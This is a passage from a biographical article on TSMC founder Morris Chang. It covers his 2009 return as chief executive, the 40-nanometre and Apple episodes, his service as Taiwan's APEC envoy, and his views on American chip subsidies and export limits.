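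On 20 May Chang, still only chairman, asked everyone TSMC had laid off to come back. Shen reports in *TSMC chairman asks all laid-off employees to return* that Chang called the dismissals "regrettable actions".

Chang had opposed layoffs based on performance ratings since the early 1970s, when he was the only senior manager at TI to object to them. He argued that supervisors each rate their own employees, so a list of the 700 worst performers in a company combines the opinions of 700 supervisors, and employees will not respect it. At TSMC the usual penalty for a very poor rating was six months' probation, after which most people went back to their old jobs or moved to more suitable ones.

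He also had a rule that layoffs saved nothing if the company would need the people again within a year, because severance came to about half a year's pay and training a new person took at least another half-year. The rule held in 2009, when TSMC's revenue rose by 88% in the second quarter and by the autumn the company could not meet demand for its advanced chips.

In 2001, when Chang was chief executive, TSMC's American subsidiary WaferTech laid off 324 people, while TSMC only froze hiring in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times. Chang later agreed when Acquired's hosts said he had never had a layoff, which seems true of Taiwan but not of the whole company.

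Chang says he had told Tsai to bring any layoff to the board, intending to ask the board to refuse it. Tsai regarded the dismissals as a response to poor performance rather than a layoff, so he did not bring them to the board.

### Chang's return and the case for Tsai

On 11 June 2009 the board made Chang chief executive again, at 77, and moved Tsai to a new post in charge of new businesses. In its announcement, TSMC (2009) said only that long-term growth needed "the best qualified manager". Chang told reporters that this was not a demotion because Tsai would still report to him, according to Taiwan Today's *Back to the future for TSMC's new CEO* (2009). In 2025 he told Acquired that the layoffs had triggered his return, and that he had also lost patience with a dispute between TSMC and Nvidia.

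Some people defended Tsai at the time. In *Change at TSMC Top Management Arouses Concern*, the journalist Ken Liu (2009) listed the complaints against Tsai, including the layoffs, delays at 40 nanometres and ground lost to competitors in an older technology. But he also reported that earnings per share had averaged NT$4.31 in Tsai's first three years, against NT$4.14 in Chang's 11 years, and that TSMC had increased its lead over UMC. The comparison slightly favours Tsai, because Chang's years included the slump of 2001 and Tsai's average left out early 2009. Chang's return did not reassure investors, and foreign institutions sold heavily the next day.

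Chang also complained that TSMC's margins were shrinking because its prices were falling faster than its costs. The accounts do not clearly show this. In July Lora Ho, the finance chief, told investors that cost savings had offset the lower prices. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 46.2%, slightly higher than a year earlier. A weaker Taiwan dollar had raised it by 3.7 percentage points, but idle capacity had lowered it by slightly more.

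### The 40-nanometre node and the Nvidia settlement

The trouble at 40 nanometres was more serious. Mark Liu, who ran the advanced technology group, told investors that TSMC had moved one and a half generations in two years. It had also made three large changes at once, printing circuits through a layer of liquid to get finer patterns, using a new insulator between the wires, and adding silicon-germanium to make the transistors faster. Yields were poor, and Nvidia, perhaps the node's largest customer, suffered most.

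Liu borrowed three directors from the research department. Their engineers found tiny defects that TSMC's instruments had missed, and made the process more tolerant of small variations. The average yield roughly doubled in the three months to late July, so some of the recovery probably began before Chang took over in mid-June. Chang argued that Liu could hardly have borrowed the directors without the extra resources going to research.

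Output then grew so quickly that TSMC struggled to get identical results from its new machines. In October Chang expected this to cut fourth-quarter gross margin by about two percentage points, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q3 2009 TSMC Earnings Conference Call* (2009).

TSMC and Nvidia still disagreed about who should pay for the damage. Besides the low yield, there was a quality problem that TSMC's quality director insisted was not the company's fault. Tsai had accepted this and offered Nvidia nothing. By Chang's account, he spent almost half of his first four or five weeks on the dispute. He worked out a sum that he thought fair to both sides, considering what Nvidia's own customers were demanding from it.

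He then told Huang he was coming to his house for pizza and salad. At eight o'clock they moved to the study, where Chang offered more than $100 million. The offer was good for 48 hours, and he would not bargain. If Huang refused, they would go to an arbitrator, as Huang had once suggested to Tsai. Huang accepted within two days.

### The bet on 28 nanometres

Early in 2009, TSMC planned $1.5 billion in capital spending for the year. Chang raised the plan to $2.3 billion in July and $2.7 billion in October. In 2010 the company spent almost $6 billion, by Acquired's figure, after nearly a decade of spending $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year.

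Chang told investors in October that TSMC had been out of advanced capacity for two quarters and would remain so "as far as the eyes can see". He also cited an analysis showing that TSMC's growth tended to follow its capital spending by one or two quarters. This is weak evidence that spending causes growth, since a company that forecasts demand well will also spend before it grows. Chang also wanted to build more because he now planned to leave a little more capacity idle, so that TSMC would not have to turn away orders when demand jumped.

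In September he brought back Chiang, who had left in 2006. Chang also ended the yearly argument over the research budget, which he had often lost at TI. He remembers fixing the budget at 8% of revenue, recession or not, but at the time he told investors that research would take 7.8% of revenue in 2009 and that 7–8% would be the norm.

With their budget secure, the researchers told Chang that 28 nanometres would be the "sweet spot", with unusually strong demand. TSMC offered two versions. One kept the traditional silicon gate, the part of a transistor that switches it on and off. The other used a metal gate on a new insulator, which leaks less current. TSMC formed the metal gate after the hottest production steps, as Intel did. IBM's partners Samsung and GlobalFoundries formed it before those steps, which simplified the process but exposed the gate to the heat. They took longer to reach large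 volumes at 28 nanometres and adopted TSMC's order of steps at the next node.

TSMC's independent directors disliked the spending plan so much that they called the company's lawyer before the board meeting. Chang showed them the forecasts but could not convince them, so he told them that he was responsible for running the company and that they had to let him go ahead. They did, and orders for smartphone chips soon filled the new fabs. Chang admits he had not foreseen how large the smartphone market would be.

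### Winning Apple

Apple bought its iPhone processors from Samsung, a rival phone maker, which Apple sued in 2011 for copying the iPhone. Chang wanted Apple's business but believed that it turned away suppliers who approached it. One evening in November 2010, Terry Gou, a relative of Chang's wife, brought the Apple vice-president Jeff Williams to dinner. Gou ran Foxconn, which assembled iPhones. Williams, who later became Apple's chief operating officer, asked TSMC to make Apple's chips and said he would allow it a 40% gross margin. TSMC was already earning about 45%, but Chang thought that Williams meant to be generous and put off discussing the price.

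A more immediate problem was that Apple wanted 20-nanometre chips. TSMC was about to start production at 28 nanometres and planned to go straight to 16. Its researchers could not develop two nodes at once, so Apple's order would delay the 16-nanometre node.

Chang accepted only half the volume Apple wanted. An Apple buyer told C.C. Wei, TSMC's head of business development, that he must be crazy. Even half the volume required billions of dollars, which TSMC borrowed after consulting Goldman Sachs. Williams suggested cancelling the dividend instead. Chang refused because about a third of the shareholders cared a great deal about it and the share price would have dropped "like hell".

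Acquired's Ben Gilbert put the investment at around $10 billion over several years, while Chang remembered "tens of billions". Chang's figure seems high for half of one customer's demand, given that TSMC as a whole spent less than $6 billion in 2010.

In February 2011 Williams called to pause the talks for two months, because Intel's leadership had asked Tim Cook, soon to be Apple's chief executive, to consider Intel. Chang waited a month and then flew to California. Over a cafeteria lunch Cook told him not to worry, because Intel did not know how to be a foundry. Chang took this to mean that Intel was not used to answering customers' requests, however unreasonable. He knew many of Intel's customers in Taiwan, and none of them liked the company.

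Chang says he was not very worried, because he thought TSMC was level with Intel in technology and better at manufacturing. Chiang disagrees about the technology. He told colleagues at the time that TSMC was behind, and his project to match the performance of Intel's transistors failed.

The participants also give different reasons for TSMC's success with Apple. According to *How TSMC convinced Apple it would be a trustworthy partner* (Barrett, 2023), Richard Thurston, then TSMC's general counsel, credits the company's protection of trade secrets. Some fabs put metal strips in their printer paper that set off an alarm if anyone carried a page out.

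Chiang credits packaging, the way a chip is mounted and connected to others. In 2009 he asked Chang for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment to develop better methods, and Chang agreed at once. The first method joined chips through a piece of silicon and cost seven cents per square millimetre. Its only customer took 50 wafers a month, and Chiang became a joke in the company. Then a Qualcomm executive told Chiang that Qualcomm would pay one cent. Chiang's team developed a cheaper version to meet that price, and he says it persuaded Apple to commit fully to TSMC.

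Each man credits the work he knew best, but they may all be right about different stages. Trust and service could have won the first order, which Chiang calls a trial with a single product, and packaging could have helped win the later ones.

TSMC then nearly lost Apple at the next node. Samsung, which had lost the 20-nanometre business, had gone straight to the following generation and received Apple's first orders for it. This shocked Chang, who had counted on converting most of the 20-nanometre equipment to make 16-nanometre chips for Apple. Williams flew to Taiwan the next week and promised that Apple would buy from TSMC as soon as TSMC was ready. It was ready about half a year later and got most of the orders. By early 2023 Apple accounted for about 23% of TSMC's business.

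### Solar cells, LEDs and the succession

Tsai's solar cell and LED businesses did badly. TSMC had hoped they would bring in $2 billion a year by 2018. Chang blames Chinese subsidies for driving down the price of solar cells, and says that a few companies held the important LED patents and would not make concessions. TSMC was also leaving the business it knew, since Tsai expected in 2009 that the new unit would sell under its own brands instead of manufacturing for others. Tsai resigned after a few years and later became chief executive of MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer.

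Chang had meanwhile begun to prepare new successors. In 2009 he recombined the two operations groups and put their marketing staff into a single business development department. He first asked Mark Liu, who needed experience with customers, to run the department. Liu declined, pointing out that he managed 10,000 people and would manage 60 or 70 in the new job. Wei, who had run the mainstream group, accepted, and so took part in the negotiations with Apple.

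In 2013 Liu and Wei became co-chief executives, while Chang remained chairman. When Chang retired in June 2018, at 86, Liu became chairman and Wei became sole chief executive. By January 2025 Wei held both posts.

Chang spent years trying to raise TSMC's gross margin to 50%, but it was still slightly below that when he left. It has since passed 55%, which he attributes partly to the company's lead in technology. By mid-2025 TSMC held about 70% of the foundry market.

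## Envoy to APEC and public views on chip policy

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies whose leaders meet once a year. Taiwan is a full member under the name "Chinese Taipei", but no Taiwanese president has attended a leaders' meeting. Seven times between 2006 and 2023, the president appointed Chang to go instead.

### Why Taiwan sends an envoy

China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, joined APEC in 1991, the same year as Taiwan. According to Global Taiwan Institute's *APEC's Continued Salience for Taiwanese Diplomacy* (2021), China signed a memorandum with APEC that allowed Taiwan to send only ministers responsible for economic affairs. Excluding Taiwan's presidents became custom in 1993, when the United States hosted the first leaders' meeting in Seattle and refused President Lee Teng-hui's request to attend. Taiwan's economics minister went in his place.

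Later hosts kept to this "Seattle Model". The United States did so again in 2023, and Taiwan's representative in Washington said that any change would need every member's support, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why Taiwan's Tsai Ing-wen may not attend Apec summit in US*. In November 2025, before its turn as host, China said that Taiwan's participation depended on the "one China" principle and the memorandum, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Taiwan's foreign ministry has long replied that the memorandum contains no such principle.

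China has also objected to some of the envoys. In 2001 it rejected President Chen Shui-bian's choice of a former vice-president, and in 2005 South Korea, under pressure from Beijing, opposed his choice of the speaker of parliament. The next year Chen chose Chang, who was 75 and still TSMC's chairman. Beijing had less to object to because Chang had never been involved in politics, and other leaders had reason to want to meet him. Taiwan's foreign minister called the choice "creative and brilliant", according to the Taipei Times (2006).

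Politicians were sometimes accepted as Taiwan's envoys to the APEC leaders' meeting. James Soong, who led a small party, represented President Tsai Ing-wen in 2016 and 2017. Tsai then chose Chang, a few months after he retired, and said his reputation put him on an equal footing with world leaders, according to Taiwan Today's *Tsai names TSMC founder Chang as envoy for APEC leaders' meeting* (2018).

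| Year | Appointed by | Host | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Chen Shui-bian | Vietnam | Hanoi |
| 2018 | Tsai Ing-wen | Papua New Guinea | Port Moresby |
| 2019 | Tsai Ing-wen | Chile | Chile cancelled the summit during mass protests |
| 2020 | Tsai Ing-wen | Malaysia | By video |
| 2021 | Tsai Ing-wen | New Zealand | By video, in July and November |
| 2022 | Tsai Ing-wen | Thailand | Bangkok |
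| 2023 | Tsai Ing-wen | United States | San Francisco |

### From Hanoi to San Francisco

In Hanoi, Chang talked often with US President George W. Bush and China's president, Hu Jintao. Bush chatted with him on the way to the leaders' group photograph, the Taipei Times reported. Chang's wife, Sophie, had researched the other leaders' spouses. She found that her daughter and Laura Bush's were volunteering for the same children's book charity in New York.

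Tsai later gave him more specific tasks. In July 2021 she asked him to call for a faster and fairer supply of COVID-19 vaccines and to urge members to uphold free trade, according to the Taiwanese Presidential Office's *President Tsai names TSMC founder Morris Chang as 2021 APEC envoy* (2021). That November he sought support for Taiwan's application to join the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries. He told the online meeting, which Xi Jinping also attended, that "Chinese Taipei" was irreplaceable in the world's high-tech supply chain.

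Chang's best-documented APEC summit is the one in Bangkok in November 2022. Tsai gave him three points to make in two closed-door speeches: members should face their disagreements over free markets and fair competition openly and look for a balance; Taiwan wanted to help build secure supply chains, especially for chips; and Taiwan had committed to net-zero emissions by 2050.

On the morning of 18 November, Xi came into the leaders' lounge and exchanged greetings with Chang. Chang congratulated Xi on the previous month's Communist Party congress, which had given Xi a third term as party leader. Xi recalled their meeting in Papua New Guinea four years earlier. Chang mentioned that he had undergone hip surgery, and Xi told him he looked well, according to *APEC Leader's Representative Morris Chang holds international press conference* (2022), from Taiwan's Presidential Office.

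When reporters in Taipei asked who had authorised the congratulations, Chang said they were his own idea. His only instruction had been that there was "no need to avoid" Xi, according to the Taiwanese Presidential Office's *2022 APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting delegation press conference* (2022), and a security official added that Tsai respected what he had done. Press reports, such as Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan's Apec rep meets China's Xi, talks chips with Harris* (2022), treated the conversation as significant because the two sides rarely spoke at that level. But Chang said that they discussed only the congress and their health, and that he gave Xi no private message from Tsai.

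Chips came up in nearly all of Chang's other conversations. US Vice-President Kamala Harris welcomed TSMC's factory in Arizona, and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, said he was pleased with the company's work in Japan. Many other delegates asked whether TSMC could make chips in their countries too. Chang would not name these delegates, and said TSMC could not spread its production over so many places.

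In San Francisco in 2023 he chatted with President Joe Biden and had longer talks with Harris and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken. He did not speak with Xi.

These summits gave Taiwan access to leaders it could seldom meet elsewhere, but produced few agreements. In 2018 Chang suggested a free-trade agreement to US Vice-President Mike Pence. Five years later, a Taiwanese minister sitting beside Chang said that Taiwan would still like to discuss tariffs and market access but understood that Washington could not decide on them yet, according to the Presidential Office's *APEC Leader's Representative Morris Chang holds international press conference* (2023). On the CPTPP, Chang could say only, in Bangkok, that every member would have to agree to admitting Taiwan.

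### Why chips cost more to make in America

While representing Taiwan abroad, Chang also argued publicly that the United States should not try to bring chipmaking home. He made his fullest case in Taiwan in April 2021, in a speech to officials and business leaders that Kevin Xu translated. Its title urged them to cherish Taiwan's advantages in making wafers.

The first advantage was Taiwan's many good engineers, technicians and operators who are willing to work in manufacturing. In *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* (2022), a Brookings Institution podcast interview a year later, Chang said that America had such people too in the 1950s and 1960s, but that from the 1970s they moved into better-paid work such as chip design and finance. He thought this was good for America but bad for chip manufacturing there.

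At a forum in Taipei in March 2023, Chang said that if a machine in a Taiwanese fab breaks down at one in the morning, it is working again by two, whereas in America it would wait until the next day (Wang, 2023, *TSMC founder warns of chip price hikes*). A chipmaking machine costs the same whether it runs or stands idle, so each lost hour raises the cost of the wafers it does process.

Chang also wants employees to stay at TSMC. In the 2021 speech he said that the company had employed 120,000 people since its founding and still had 50,000 of them, and concluded that only 3–4% left each year. The long-run average must have been higher. Some 70,000 departures over 34 years come to about 4% a year of a workforce of 50,000, but TSMC was much smaller for most of that time.

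The second advantage was that TSMC's sites and suppliers are close together. Its three main sites in Taiwan are on one high-speed railway line, so the company can move a thousand engineers from one to another for a year without moving their families. Those who cannot commute stay in company dormitories and go home at weekends. "How do you do that in Arizona?" Chang asked. Suppliers of gases and silicon wafers are nearby, as are the companies that package and test the finished chips. Foreign equipment makers such as ASML also keep service bases and training centres on the island.

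At MIT in October 2023, Chang said that the learning curve depends on physical proximity. "Learning is local," he said, according to MIT News. He did not expect Taiwan to keep its lead forever. He thought a country's strength in chipmaking depended on its stage of development, and that India, Vietnam or Indonesia might have that strength in a few decades.

In the 2021 speech, Chang used the same test to rank Taiwan's competitors. The United States had better land, water and electricity, he said, but it lacked the people, and subsidies that lasted a few years could not make up for a permanent disadvantage. Mainland China had spent tens of billions of dollars over 20 years and was still more than five years behind TSMC in manufacturing, so he did not yet consider it a rival. He considered Samsung, in South Korea, the strong competitor because it had a similar workforce and also kept its factories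 close together.

Chang added that managers also struggle when they move to another country. After rising almost to the top of a large American company, he had found running a much smaller organisation in Taiwan disorienting, and he expected Taiwanese managers to have the same trouble in America.

### The "exercise in futility"

Chang's main evidence was TSMC's American factory, WaferTech, in Camas, Washington. TSMC had expected costs there to match Taiwan's, an expectation Chang called "extremely naive" when he spoke to Brookings. Over 25 years the company replaced managers and engineers, trying both Americans and Taiwanese. The factory improved, but the same product still cost about 50% more to make there than in Taiwan.

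This is better evidence than a bad first year would be, because it rules out start-up problems. But it still comes from only one factory, with about a thousand workers, which TSMC chose not to expand. Some of the gap could be due to the factory's small size rather than its location.

In the same interview, in April 2022, Chang criticized the effort to expand American chipmaking, for which Congress was then considering tens of billions of dollars in subsidies. He called it "a wasteful and expensive exercise in futility". He expected it to increase production somewhat, but at a unit cost too high to compete in the world market.

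Chang thought the money would not be enough because a grant towards building a fab does not cover the higher cost of making each chip. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make in Taiwan and $150 in America. For the American fab to compete on price, somebody has to cover the $50 difference on every chip for as long as the gap lasts. In March 2023 Chang said that 50% had been an underestimate and that American costs might be double Taiwan's, which would raise the difference to $100 a chip.

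Chang was not neutral, since the subsidies were also meant for TSMC's competitors, such as Intel. The podcast's hosts mentioned that TSMC gives money to Brookings.

### Arizona

TSMC was by then building in Arizona. It had announced a $12 billion factory there in 2020, after Chang retired, and he told Brookings that it did so "at the urging of the U.S. government". Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in December 2022 that the company built new fabs to meet customers' demand, not to please foreign governments, according to Fortune (2022). Apple was to be the Arizona factory's largest customer, so both men may be right, though customers wanted an American supply partly for political reasons.

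On 6 December 2022 TSMC held a ceremony in Phoenix to mark the arrival of the first machines. President Biden (2022), in *Remarks at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Facility in Phoenix, Arizona*, thanked Chang by name. In his own speech, Chang said he had dreamed of building fabs in America since founding TSMC, but that in Camas the dream had become a nightmare of problems with costs, people and culture. According to the transcript in Interconnected's *Globalization is dead and no one is listening*, he also said, "Globalization is almost dead. Free trade is almost dead," and that he did not expect them back for a while.

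He nevertheless expected the Arizona factory to succeed. Before it made any wafers, TSMC had hired almost 600 engineers in America and trained them in Taiwan for a year or more, along with about as many Taiwanese. His optimism was consistent with what he had told Brookings eight months earlier, because a factory can work well and still be expensive. In Bangkok, two weeks before the ceremony, he had said that American costs were at least 50% higher but that this did not rule out moving a very small part of TSMC's capacity there.

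So far the factory has done better than "futility" suggests. In January 2025 Wei told investors that the first Arizona fab had started volume production at 4 nanometres in the previous quarter, with a yield comparable to Taiwan's. Although Chang had predicted that American production would grow only "somewhat", in March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, from $40 billion at the end of 2022.

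Chang has a better case on cost. Even with equal yields, a fab abroad may cost more to build, staff and supply. TSMC told investors in 2025 that its new fabs in Arizona and Japan would reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points in each of the next five years. That supports Chang's view that chips cost more to make outside Taiwan, but it does not show that they cost 50% more, let alone double. The Camas fab stayed profitable with costs 50% above Taiwan's, so a fab can be uncompetitive by Chang's standard and still be worth running.

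### The security argument

Defenders of the subsidies can accept everything Chang says about cost. They worry that the world gets most of its advanced chips from an island that China might blockade or attack. On this view, the extra cost is insurance against that risk. When TSMC announced the Arizona factory, the State Department said the project would strengthen national security.

Chang had anticipated this. He told Brookings that he assumed there would be no war, and that if one came, America would "have more than chips to worry about". But people buy insurance for such cases, and losing the supply of advanced chips would make a war worse. A blockade or a major earthquake could cut off the supply without a war.

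He made a stronger point at the 2023 forum, where he said the American defence industry needs only an insignificant number of chips. If so, a few fabs could supply the armed forces, and security would not justify trying to rebuild the whole industry. The disagreement is then about how much of the civilian economy the United States wants to protect from chip shortages. Chang warned that higher costs would slow the spread of chips into more products, though this is unlikely while TSMC's American fabs make only a very small part of its output.

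### China, export limits and free trade

Chang has been more sympathetic to American limits on China. In the 2007 interview with SEMI, he noted that the United States was the strictest member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries restrict exports of weapons and technology with military uses. He said Taiwan should perhaps be equally strict about letting its chip technology go to China.

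By 2022 American rules had stopped TSMC from supplying its Chinese customer Huawei, and Chang told Brookings that the good days when TSMC could serve everybody were gone. Even so, in a TEGNA clip from the March 2023 forum, he said of the effort to slow China's progress in chips, "I really have no quarrel with that", and added that he might even say he supported it.

Reports of that forum differ on how far Chang's support went. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Founder Supports US Chip Sanctions on China*, he also backed the Chips Act, the American subsidy law. Wang reports that Chang was perplexed by the policy of moving production to America or to friendly countries. Wang's version fits better with what Chang said before and after. According to TechCentral, Chang also complained that "friendshore does not include Taiwan", because the US commerce secretary had called the island too dangerous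 to rely on. In January 2026 the same outlet reported that the United States and Taiwan had agreed on a supply-chain pact for AI and chips.

In San Francisco in November 2023, he again supported the export limits, speaking from TSMC's point of view, but would not say whether they worked. A few weeks earlier, he had told his MIT audience that without national security "we will lose everything", and that the two powers should avoid even a cold war if they could.

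Chang narrowed his remark about globalisation over time. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Is Globalization Over?*, replied that globalisation, the growing interdependence between continents, has many forms besides trade and was not over. By March 2023 Chang was saying only that globalisation was dead "in the chip sector" and that free trade was in danger. In November he said his view had not changed, at least on free trade in chips, a claim Nye's objection does not address.

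### Since 2023

Chang's work as envoy ended with Tsai's presidency in May 2024. In 2025 he gave the long interview to Acquired, mostly about TSMC's past. Journalists still write about the Phoenix speech. *Quote of the day by TSMC founder Morris Chang* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) discussed it nearly four years after he gave it. Chang turned 95 in July 2026.

People often take Chang's opinions for TSMC's, and he sometimes says "we" when he talks about the company. In the 2021 speech he said he was retired and, by his own choice, had no authority there, and he counted TSMC among the audiences he was trying to persuade. When a reporter in San Francisco asked about the difficulties in Arizona, he said that was a question for TSMC, but that as far as he knew the company was solving them one by one.
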